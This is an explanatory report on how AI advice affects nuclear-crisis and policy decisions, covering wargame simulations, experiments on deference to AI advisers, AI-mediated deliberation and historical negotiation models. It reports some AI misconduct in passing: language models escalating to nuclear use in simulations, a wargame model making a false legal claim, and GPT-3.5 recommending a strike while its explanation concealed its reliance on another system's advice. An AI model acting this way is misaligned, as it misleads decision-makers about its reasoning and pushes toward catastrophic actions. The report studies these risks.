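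In Keay's simulations, the first use of nuclear weapons tends to come when a state is about to lose a regional war, not when its survival is at stake. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and decisive victories are rare. Keay says his exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. But he also built insights from human exercises and official doctrine into the simulation, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. A model given the idea that limited nuclear use is most plausible when a regional war is going badly will tend to reproduce it. Keay also gives no figures for how common each pattern was.

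Running more simulations would not solve this. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. Keay argues more convincingly that nuclear strategy already rests on very little evidence, a few crises and some small wargames, and that planners could use simulations to find assumptions they did not know they were making. Simulations do not have to be accurate to be useful in this way. If one run in 500 shows a harmless-looking troop movement leading to a nuclear alert, an officer can examine that sequence and decide whether it is plausible. But the officer might also mistake the result for a real-world probability and report a 0.2% chance.

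The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* goes further. It cites the 95% figure and rules out giving a computer the launch decision, but argues that the American military should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate and how adversaries might react. Payne's models got these judgements wrong at the end of several games. Panda and Reddie prefer to leave the strategic decisions in a wargame to people and use AI for laborious work such as writing scenarios, working out the results of moves and recording what happens. This would ease the shortage of evidence, since cheaper games would allow more of them to be run with human players.

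### An AI Russia against NATO officers

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a simulated crisis in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. In each of the five turns, the participants had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority.

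The model kept up a coherent campaign. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil, and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some of the officers wanted to keep pressing, while others wanted to hold back for fear of losing the argument in public. Such an exercise can be used to find out where allies would split, even if the model doesn't predict what Russia would really do.

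Four specialists on Russia reviewed the results, and they and the attachés thought the model was too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, never tried personal pressure between heads of state, and never reacted out of proportion. One reviewer observed that people don't always associate logic and restraint with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes the model's behaviour partly to the institute's instructions, which gave it a scoring system that penalised escalation. Payne's simulation, which rewarded escalation, led to nuclear war, whereas the institute's simulated Russia stayed below the threshold of open conflict throughout.

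Training against this opponent might lead officers to expect a more careful Russia than the real one, while training against Payne's models might lead them to expect an attack at any moment. Either expectation would change how they interpret a real warning.

The model also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy, and it justified a closed zone around the platform by citing a maritime safety convention that does not provide for one. Although the organisers had a supervisor checking its moves for obvious errors, the legal claim still reached the players, and the Latvian attaché spotted the mistake.

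## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

The Latvian attaché who caught the model's false legal claim in the Svalbard exercise knew the subject and had half an hour to think. A president facing a missile warning would know less about the subject and have less time. Researchers have studied people whose knowledge and time fall between the two, giving AI advice to some, withholding it from others and scoring everyone's answers. These experiments are the best evidence on whether advice improves decisions, and they also measure how often people follow wrong advice.

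### A false warning in a simulated crisis

The experiment that most closely resembles a nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis. The student wanted to put people in roughly Petrov's position in 1983, with a computer reporting an attack that the other evidence did not support. Each of 113 participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had a minute and 45 seconds to study 25 early warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea was about to launch, and decide whether to strike first.

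One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though the student had fixed its contents in advance. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI adviser was reliable all four times for one of the two groups with AI advice, but for the other it once gave an absurdly high estimate in a crisis that plainly posed little danger.

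In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people who had found the AI reliable, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen it fail. People with the reliable AI also raised their own estimates of the danger, even though it had used the same 25 indicators they could see.

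These percentages come from small groups. Only one way of dividing the 113 participants matches all three: 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable adviser, 3 among 34 with no AI, and 4 among 44 who had seen a failure. The result therefore depends on about eight extra launches, and the true gap between the first two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 41 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested their response to a false warning. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so participants may have been deferring to confident advice in general rather than to a machine in particular.

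The student gives reasons why the effect could be smaller or larger in a real crisis. It could be smaller because officers would presumably concentrate harder with lives at stake, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could be larger because officers and leaders would be under far more stress, their system might analyse thousands of indicators that nobody had time to check, and they might have trusted it for years rather than for four rounds of a survey.

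The most encouraging result is the effect of seeing the AI fail once, which a military could easily stage in a simulator. But the people who saw that failure had an adviser that was wrong one time in four, so they had good reason to distrust it. No armed force would keep such a system, so training would have to make officers doubt one that was almost always right, which is much harder. And because the test crisis was a false alarm, the experiment can't show whether the same people would also have dismissed a true warning.

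The student also gave the survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each condition. Without an adviser, neither model launched in the final crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation left out the adviser and described the indicators themselves as alarming. Both models are long out of date, but the results suggest a risk in having one AI check another. If the second system reads the first one's conclusion, it may repeat it and give an explanation that hides this. The student recommends running such systems separately and never feeding one's output to the other.

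### Aircraft spotters and cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that does include human advisers. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still being tested.

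People changed their answers 23% of the time. They switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when it was described as still in testing. So some of the deference in the Petrov-type experiment may have had little to do with the adviser being a machine, though spotting aircraft is very different from deciding to start a nuclear war.

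Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They scored each person's knowledge, experience and familiarity with AI, and found that reliance rises and then falls as scores increase. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. A minister who has used a chatbot for a year but never studied how it works may well be near the peak. The estimate for the highest scorers is the least certain, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

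Soldiers might behave differently from the public, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture was enough to determine the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

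Those figures are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

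West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and its limits, and that training may explain the difference. But the researchers could not assign people to West Point at random, and they say they cannot prove that training was the cause. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give. The gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores.

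The cadets were harder to mislead than the public but about as likely to reject correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Both figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of trials is about what it would be if they had included every easy round with an AI adviser. Many of the "rejections" may therefore have come from people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

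Trusting a machine too much or too little has led to deaths in both cases. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and three people died, partly because the crews normally relied on the automatic settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

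An institution can also require its staff to trust a system more than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues think the first reports about Israel's Lavender system, which described officers approving each name in seconds, were probably wrong. They think its use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, better training for the officers would have changed little.

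### Caseworkers, examiners and a central bank

Some trials test how professionals use AI advice on problems from their own jobs. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. Those who had no help got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion next to every question. The researchers had written right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

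Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 27 percentage points higher than those with no help. A chatbot that was right only 53% to 73% of the time still added 8 points. But wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 38% to about 20% on the questions where some people saw them. The drop was worst on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of caseworkers could answer unaided, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

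The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy and their estimates of it was only 0.04. They said they followed its advice about 70% of the time, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with its quality. People who use a chatbot this way follow too much bad advice and reject too much good advice. Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot scored only about 76%, and those with a perfect one scored 65% on the hardest questions.

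The chatbot's users benefited on average, but Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, found no such gain among eight examiners who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. They built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers, using a small open model that could run on the state's secure computers. In a randomised trial on old cases, examiners alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Senior staff then compared the drafts without knowing which ones the tool had helped produce. They saw no significant difference in quality. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance.

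All eight examiners nevertheless called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. The reviewers also tended to prefer the AI's drafts to the questionnaires the state had originally sent. But the examiners' unaided drafts in the trial beat the old questionnaires too, perhaps because these examiners were unusually good, had no backlog to clear, or took more care when watched. A government that relied on user surveys and a before-and-after comparison would have missed this and judged the tool a success. Officers could similarly overrate a crisis adviser if they compared its record with the muddled handling of past crises instead of with a well-run exercise.

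Results can also differ between tasks within one institution. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the Central Bank of Ireland gave GPT-4o to some of 143 staff volunteers. On questions about insurers' reports, staff with the AI wrote answers that were 17% better and finished in 33 minutes instead of 50. Staff who had it while analysing a large set of insurance data did 12% worse and were no faster.

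The AI helped most when the answer was in one part of a document, and people with the AI did worse on questions that required evidence from throughout it. Intelligence assessments usually require this kind of evidence-gathering, though newer models are likely to be better at it than GPT-4o was. The weaker half of the staff gained most on the document task, as did the two examiners in Colorado who said the tool often helped them find new topics.

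### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Hundreds of experiments have tested whether people work better with AI, and *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 of them. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 74% of people without it.

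But people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as they do in most crisis decisions. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same AI accuracy and the same screen layout for different tasks:

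| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These experiments suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one can't tell when the AI is wrong either, so their corrections mostly make the decisions worse.

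The experiments in that analysis ended in mid-2023, and most did not involve chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* on 26 October 2026. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the first. As in the first analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second result is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include a score for the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may contain errors.

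On average, the stronger the AI, the more performance suffers when a person makes the final decision. This is a problem for decision support because AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark by July 2026. An official who adjusts such a system's forecasts will usually make them worse.

Supporters can reasonably reply that nobody in this debate proposes to hand the launch decision to AI. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say that people alone are a sensible baseline where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and AI advice improves on that baseline. Averages also treat all mistakes alike, whereas a person is kept in charge to catch the rare disastrous one. The experiments cannot show whether people do that, because few include any disasters.

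How people and AI divide the work may matter more than how good either is. In most of the earlier experiments, the person and the AI each made a complete judgement, and the person then chose. Only three experiments gave each a separate part of the task, and their results were positive but too few to be conclusive. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people alone than the other experiments did. They also did better relative to whichever was stronger alone, the person or the AI. These comparisons are exploratory, since the researchers who divided the work may also have chosen more suitable tasks.

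The 2024 analysis found that an AI's explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answers. One possible reason is that chatbots explain their answers better than older systems did. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do more harm than a number with no explanation, and an average gain would not show this.

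### Forecasting with an AI assistant

In the most relevant experiment on forecasting, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six real events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. One group could consult an assistant instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters. A second group had an assistant designed to be overconfident and prone to ignoring base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

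Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group, so the biased assistant was nearly as helpful as the good one. One question with extreme answers distorted these results. Without it, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the biased one. Schoenegger and colleagues call for more research into how robust the pattern is.

If a badly biased assistant can still help, some of the benefit probably comes from the conversation itself, which may prompt people to look up facts or consider another side. But ignoring base rates is dangerous in an adviser on nuclear war, where the low chance of an attack on any given night is the best reason to doubt an alarm. A test with six questions about ordinary events would not measure how much harm this could do.

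AI advice can also improve each person's judgement while making the group's collective judgement worse. Suppose ten analysts make independent forecasts that are typically 10 points off. Their errors partly cancel, so the average forecast is about 3 points off. If an AI assistant halves each analyst's error to 5 points but gives them all the same error, the average will be 5 points off. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research that found this trade-off. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for the trade-off and found no consistent sign of it, perhaps because people asked the assistant different things. A cabinet whose members all consult one system at the same time could be more vulnerable to it.

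Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters plus AI, but simply averaging their forecasts does not guarantee that. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which every combination of people and models scored below the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This does not rule out gains when people and AI work through a question together. Schoenegger and colleagues describe an older competition, run by an American intelligence research agency, in which a system that combined people's forecasts with statistical models beat people alone, though those models were much weaker than today's.

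People tend to move only part of the way toward an AI forecast, even when they trust it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) found that, in a forecasting game with 69 players, people who received advice from two AI systems still gave their own first guess about a third of the weight. When players had to take an extra step to get one of the forecasts, some never asked for it, and others tried to get it and failed.

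Liu and Sinchaisri also consider how an adviser should respond when it knows its client may also consult an AI. Suppose a leader thinks the chance of war is 20% and gives equal weight to every source, including their own estimate. An intelligence agency believes the chance is 30% and expects the leader's AI assistant to say 10%. The agency can bring the leader to 30% by reporting 60%, because the average of 20, 10 and 60 is 30. But if the leader never asks the assistant, the average of 20 and 60 is 40, so the leader ends up with a higher estimate than the agency's own.

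In the game, a simple correction of this kind made people's final forecasts more accurate on average, though some error remained. In a government, it would also put a false number on record, which other officials or allies might believe. An accurate AI assistant could therefore make a leader's human advisers less honest.

### When advice helps

An adviser's accuracy matters less than how it compares with what people can do alone. Suppose right advice raises the chance of a correct decision by G percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by L points. The advice then helps on average only if the adviser is right more often than L ÷ (G + L). The table applies this to the caseworkers, the Petrov-type experiment and a hypothetical crew of experienced officers, who are assumed to be misled by wrong advice as badly as the volunteers were. The two warning rows cover only false alarms and assume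 that people who get right advice always decide correctly.

| Situation | Correct without AI | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 38% | 35 | 18 | 34% |
| Petrov-type experiment | 91% | 9 at most | 23 | 72% |
| Experienced officers (invented) | 99% | 1 at most | 23 | 96% |

Officers dismissed every serious false alarm on record from 1979 to 1995, so better advice could hardly have improved their final decisions, though it might have ended the alerts sooner. An AI adviser can probably help more with questions that people answer badly on their own, such as what a rival's build-up over several weeks means. Analysts also have time to challenge its advice on those questions.

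Break-even accuracy can change, because people check a reliable system less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the adviser could therefore make each remaining mistake more harmful, just as a rare false alarm is more convincing when it comes from a better warning system.

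Users need an independent way to notice the AI's mistakes. The bird spotters knew what birds look like, but the caseworkers mostly had no such check. An officer can't check a bare estimate that an attack is 67% likely, but can confirm by telephone that the satellites and the radars disagree. Having AI flag such conflicts while people judge what they mean also divides the work.

An AI adviser could also stay silent when it has little to add. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of financial decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Participants were not told whether the advice was right. Those who considered themselves experts gradually stopped taking constant advice, even though it was always sound, apparently because evaluating it was tiring. Selective advice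 largely prevented this. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less advice when the AI was sometimes silent. A general and a newly elected president might therefore need different settings. Silence during a real alarm could also seem like reassurance.

Feedback is the hardest part of training to supply. In the Petrov-type experiment, people learned the truth after every practice crisis, and a single visible failure changed what they did next. Warning crews can get similar feedback from simulators and from recordings of real launches, sensor faults and sunlight. Leaders cannot get the same practice in judging intentions, because a crisis that ends peacefully seldom shows whether the advice was right.

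Training officers with staged AI failures will also make them doubt some true warnings. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can accept that. A country that expects to lose its missiles if it waits may decide against the training, and its officers would then be the most likely to act on a machine's mistake.

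## Political decisions, deliberation and negotiation

The caseworkers and cadets in those experiments decided alone, but governments mostly decide in groups. An AI system could help ministers agree on a policy, or rival states agree on terms, by finding a position that everyone involved can accept. Forethought hopes negotiation tools will do this. Researchers have tested one such system with thousands of people, and diplomats have used simpler computer models in treaty talks since the 1970s.

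### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe an AI mediator that they built at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like a mediator who goes from room to room, because the people in a group never speak to one another. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a group of about five goes through these steps:

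- Each person has five minutes to write a short opinion in private.
- One language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
- Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. Software treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the drafts that did best.
- The participants rank those drafts themselves, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
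- The models use the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the participants rank those too.

The election uses rankings and ignores how strongly people feel, so they have less to gain from exaggerating. It also stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose five people in a group of nine favour a compromise that comes in two nearly identical versions, and the other four favour a rival draft. If everyone voted for a favourite, the two versions might get three votes and two, and the rival would win with four. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute most of the system's success to this simulated election and less to drafting alone.

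### What the trials found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each as mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus for every statement that their group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view. The margin is modest, and the mediators were amateurs who received no criticism to help them improve their drafts.

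The researchers also scored agreement within each group by subtracting the minority's share of members from the majority's. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and a unanimous group scores 100. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain amounts to about one net change of side in every five discussions.

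Another 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their scores did not change, so seeing other people's views was not enough. But groups also seemed to converge in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that mediation itself caused the convergence. The machine's main advantages would then be speed and scale. It produced statements in seconds, while people needed several minutes, and a person could not combine a thousand opinions.

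One danger is that such a system will favor the majority. The minority held 29% of opinions on average, and its views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority, in about 30% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They discussed nine subjects over three weekly sessions, and there was some evidence that groups' views moved in the same direction on five. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements explained the shifts. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, however, this one had no expert witnesses.

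Participants in these trials discussed questions they had no power to settle, and the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. A minister defending a budget, or a general defending a war plan, has far more to lose by agreeing.

### Agreement is not the same as deliberation

Tessler and several of the same colleagues acknowledge much of this in their 2026 assessment. The machine cannot check facts, so a group with false beliefs may get a well-written statement of them. With thousands of participants, it might also settle on bland wording that nobody objects to. The researchers suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among tables and groups of tables. People could then inspect how the final statement came about, but nobody has yet shown that this method works.

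The machine's most serious gap for diplomacy is that it relies on people being sincere. Tessler and colleagues do not know whether participants would deliberate in good faith if the political stakes were real, and they note that repeat users may learn to manipulate the system. Sincerity is a risky assumption about states, which, as Fearon argued, have a motive to bluff. The assessment mentions negotiations between states over the text of an agreement only as a speculative use, perhaps for an opening phase.

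Other critics object to the goal itself. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the design overemphasises agreement and reduces participation to writing and rating opinions in private. An AI model proposed the questions and the developers vetted them, so participants had no say over the agenda. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) summarises an objection by the philosopher Alessandro Volpe that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not want deliberation organised around consensus. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo (2025) worry that treating democracy's problems as technical faults takes the politics out of them.

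The developers can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that a statement of common ground can record disagreement as well as agreement, and that people may accept an outcome because the process was fair. But the machine's training rewarded it for endorsement, and Zaghouani reports that critics consider endorsement alone a poor measure of how well people deliberated.

The distinction matters in a crisis. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers leaned toward an air strike on the missile sites. Several days of argument moved the majority toward a naval blockade. A tool that had collected everyone's opinion on the first morning and written up the common ground might well have produced a persuasive case for an air strike. The argument was valuable because it changed what the advisers thought the options were. A president also needs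 to hear the best case against the favoured option, even if nobody in the room believes it.

Zaghouani proposes a design that would keep more of the disagreement. Each statement would include a line listing the unresolved conflicts, participants could trace each clause to the opinions behind it and challenge it, and people would have a veto over the result. This is only a blueprint, but a cabinet could adopt most of it without new technology.

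### The seabed mining model

Computers have helped governments reach agreement in at least two well-documented cases, neither involving anything like a language model. In the 1970s, delegates negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had to decide how much companies would pay to mine metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor. Nobody had run such a mine, so the delegates were arguing about profits they could only estimate.

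A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, built a simulation of the technology and economics of a mining project. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, credit it with helping to bring consensus. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe the negotiation in *Getting to Yes* (1981). India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed that companies pay an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted none. The model indicated that paying so much, years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible, and the Indian delegate agreed to reconsider. It also indicated that companies could afford some initial fee. American officials, who had relied mostly on the mining companies for information, changed their position too.

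Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four negotiations in which computer models helped mediate, including the Law of the Sea. He argues that a model that seems independent and credible lets adversaries leave entrenched positions without conceding to their opponents. It is easier for a delegate to tell the government at home that the figures have changed than to explain why the other side won.

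The model's contribution is hard to separate from the effect of how the talks were run. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who chaired the negotiating group, describes shrinking it in stages from about 140 delegations to some 30 experts, and then to four countries: Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan for the developing world, and the United States. Such a small group, meeting privately, might have reached a deal even with worse numbers. Nyhart also had an interest in the model's reputation. He and Samarasan describe their 1987 paper as an argument that does not rest on research findings.

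The negotiators' agreement about money did not lead them to agree on the convention. At the final session the United States demanded a recorded vote and voted against the text, which passed by 130 to 4 with 17 abstentions. The International Seabed Authority (2022), which now regulates this mining, attributes the convention's rejection mainly to the failure to resolve philosophical and ideological disputes about the seabed. Sebenius had warned that the rationality a model offers may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash.

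### The acid rain model

The other case concerned sulphur from power stations that crossed European borders and fell as acid rain. A first agreement in 1985 set the same 30% emissions cut for every country that signed, although a tonne of sulphur did far more damage from some places than from others. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, built a model called RAINS to find a better way to divide the cuts. It combined each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them with data on where the wind carried the sulphur and how much acid the soils and lakes there could absorb. It then searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a given target for protecting nature.

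Negotiators used those results as the starting point for a new protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. They chose a scenario that would close 60% of the gap between the acid falling and the amount that ecosystems could tolerate, which meant a different target for each country. Governments then used the model's targets as a common reference point and bargained over how far each would depart from them. Britain, for instance, committed to an 80% cut but got until 2010 to make it.

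Several features made RAINS acceptable to governments on both sides of the Cold War. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries had founded the institute together in 1972, so no side owned it. Governments supplied much of the data on their own emissions and could check how the model treated them. The model also used explicit equations, so an official who disliked a result could find the assumption responsible and dispute it.

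### Could nuclear rivals trust a model?

Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, argues that a computer model is likely to help in a dispute only if everybody accepts its use, understands it at some level, and feels that they own the process. Otherwise each side brings its own model, and the talks become, in a phrase he borrows, "the battle of the printout". He also criticises the usual practice of leaving the model to technical experts while the policymakers wait for the answer, because experts have interests too.

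Language models meet these conditions badly. The leading ones come from American and Chinese companies, so in a dispute between the two countries at least one side would be relying on its rival's supplier. Nobody can trace a recommendation to an equation, and in the wargame experiments a change of wording or language could reverse the advice. Even a transparent model can often mislead an official. In a paper on mining payments, the International Seabed Authority explains that a royalty of 2% on the value of the metal in nodules comes to about 4.8% of the price of the nodules. A later MIT model used metal value as the basis, and the Authority's draft rules reflect it. A delegate who applied the 2% to the price of the nodules would underestimate the payment by more than half. The delegate could check how the royalty is defined, but a language model's recommendation might have no such definition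 to check.

Ownership is the easiest condition to meet. Two governments could choose an open model together, agree on the documents it reads and the questions it answers, and run identical copies in both capitals. Finding suitable questions is harder. Nobody knew what a seabed mine would earn, so the delegates had little to hide and could learn together. Nuclear rivals know a good deal about their own forces and intentions that they would never enter into a shared system. A joint model is more promising for questions neither side knows the answer to, such as how much soot a limited nuclear war would put into the stratosphere or how a failed satellite would look to each side's commanders.

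Researchers are already developing AI tools for diplomacy and arms control. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, was developing a tool that drew on past peace agreements to look for terms that might end the war in Ukraine. The South China Morning Post reported the same year that the China Institute of Atomic Energy had designed a system that uses a neural network to tell real warheads from decoys. A screen full of holes would stand between the warhead and the detector, so that inspectors could confirm that the warhead was genuine without learning how it was built. The researchers trained the network on simulated warheads.

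Such a system could make a treaty easier to accept, but governments have to want the treaty. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases in 2020 because of the pandemic. The visits never resumed under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. Both countries had workable inspection methods throughout, but the visits stayed suspended because relations had collapsed, and better software would not have changed that.

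### Whether officials act on good evidence

Good advice helps only if it changes what officials do. According to 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, researchers know little about how much decisions improve in practice when people use better forecasting methods, especially in large organisations. It adds that institutions are hard to persuade when a technique's benefits are difficult to demonstrate. The benefits of a tool for preventing nuclear war would be difficult to demonstrate.

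Research on whether evidence changes ordinary policy is mixed. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told randomly selected Brazilian mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. So some officials act on evidence, at least when doing so is cheap and brings in money.

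*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of their own letters and messages. The cities later adopted the tested improvement in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had changed a letter that the city was already sending, because staff could keep using the new version without setting anything up. For AI advice, this suggests that a forecast added to the president's existing morning briefing would have a better chance of being used than a separate system, however accurate.

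Officials may also read evidence selectively. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that policymakers gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad, and paid too little attention to the uncertainty of results. An AI adviser that reports a probability with a wide range could therefore influence them as much as one that claims to be certain.

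### Accurate warnings that changed little

Governments can be slow to act even after a correct forecast, as the early warnings about COVID-19 show. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses machine learning to scan news and health reports, alerted its clients to an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time, on 30 January 2020. Many European governments and the United States did not impose major restrictions until March. From BlueDot's warning alone, a health minister could not have known how bad the outbreak would be or what to do about it.

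American intelligence correctly predicted Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine and, unusually, the White House publicised the prediction for weeks. President Zelensky asked other leaders not to spread panic, later explaining that he had feared for Ukraine's economy. French military intelligence saw the same Russian military build-up but judged an invasion unlikely because conquering Ukraine would bring Russia such heavy losses. It was right about the losses but misjudged how the Kremlin viewed them. The publicity may have helped allies respond together once the war began, but it did not prevent the invasion, because Putin, who had the power to stop it, was planning it.

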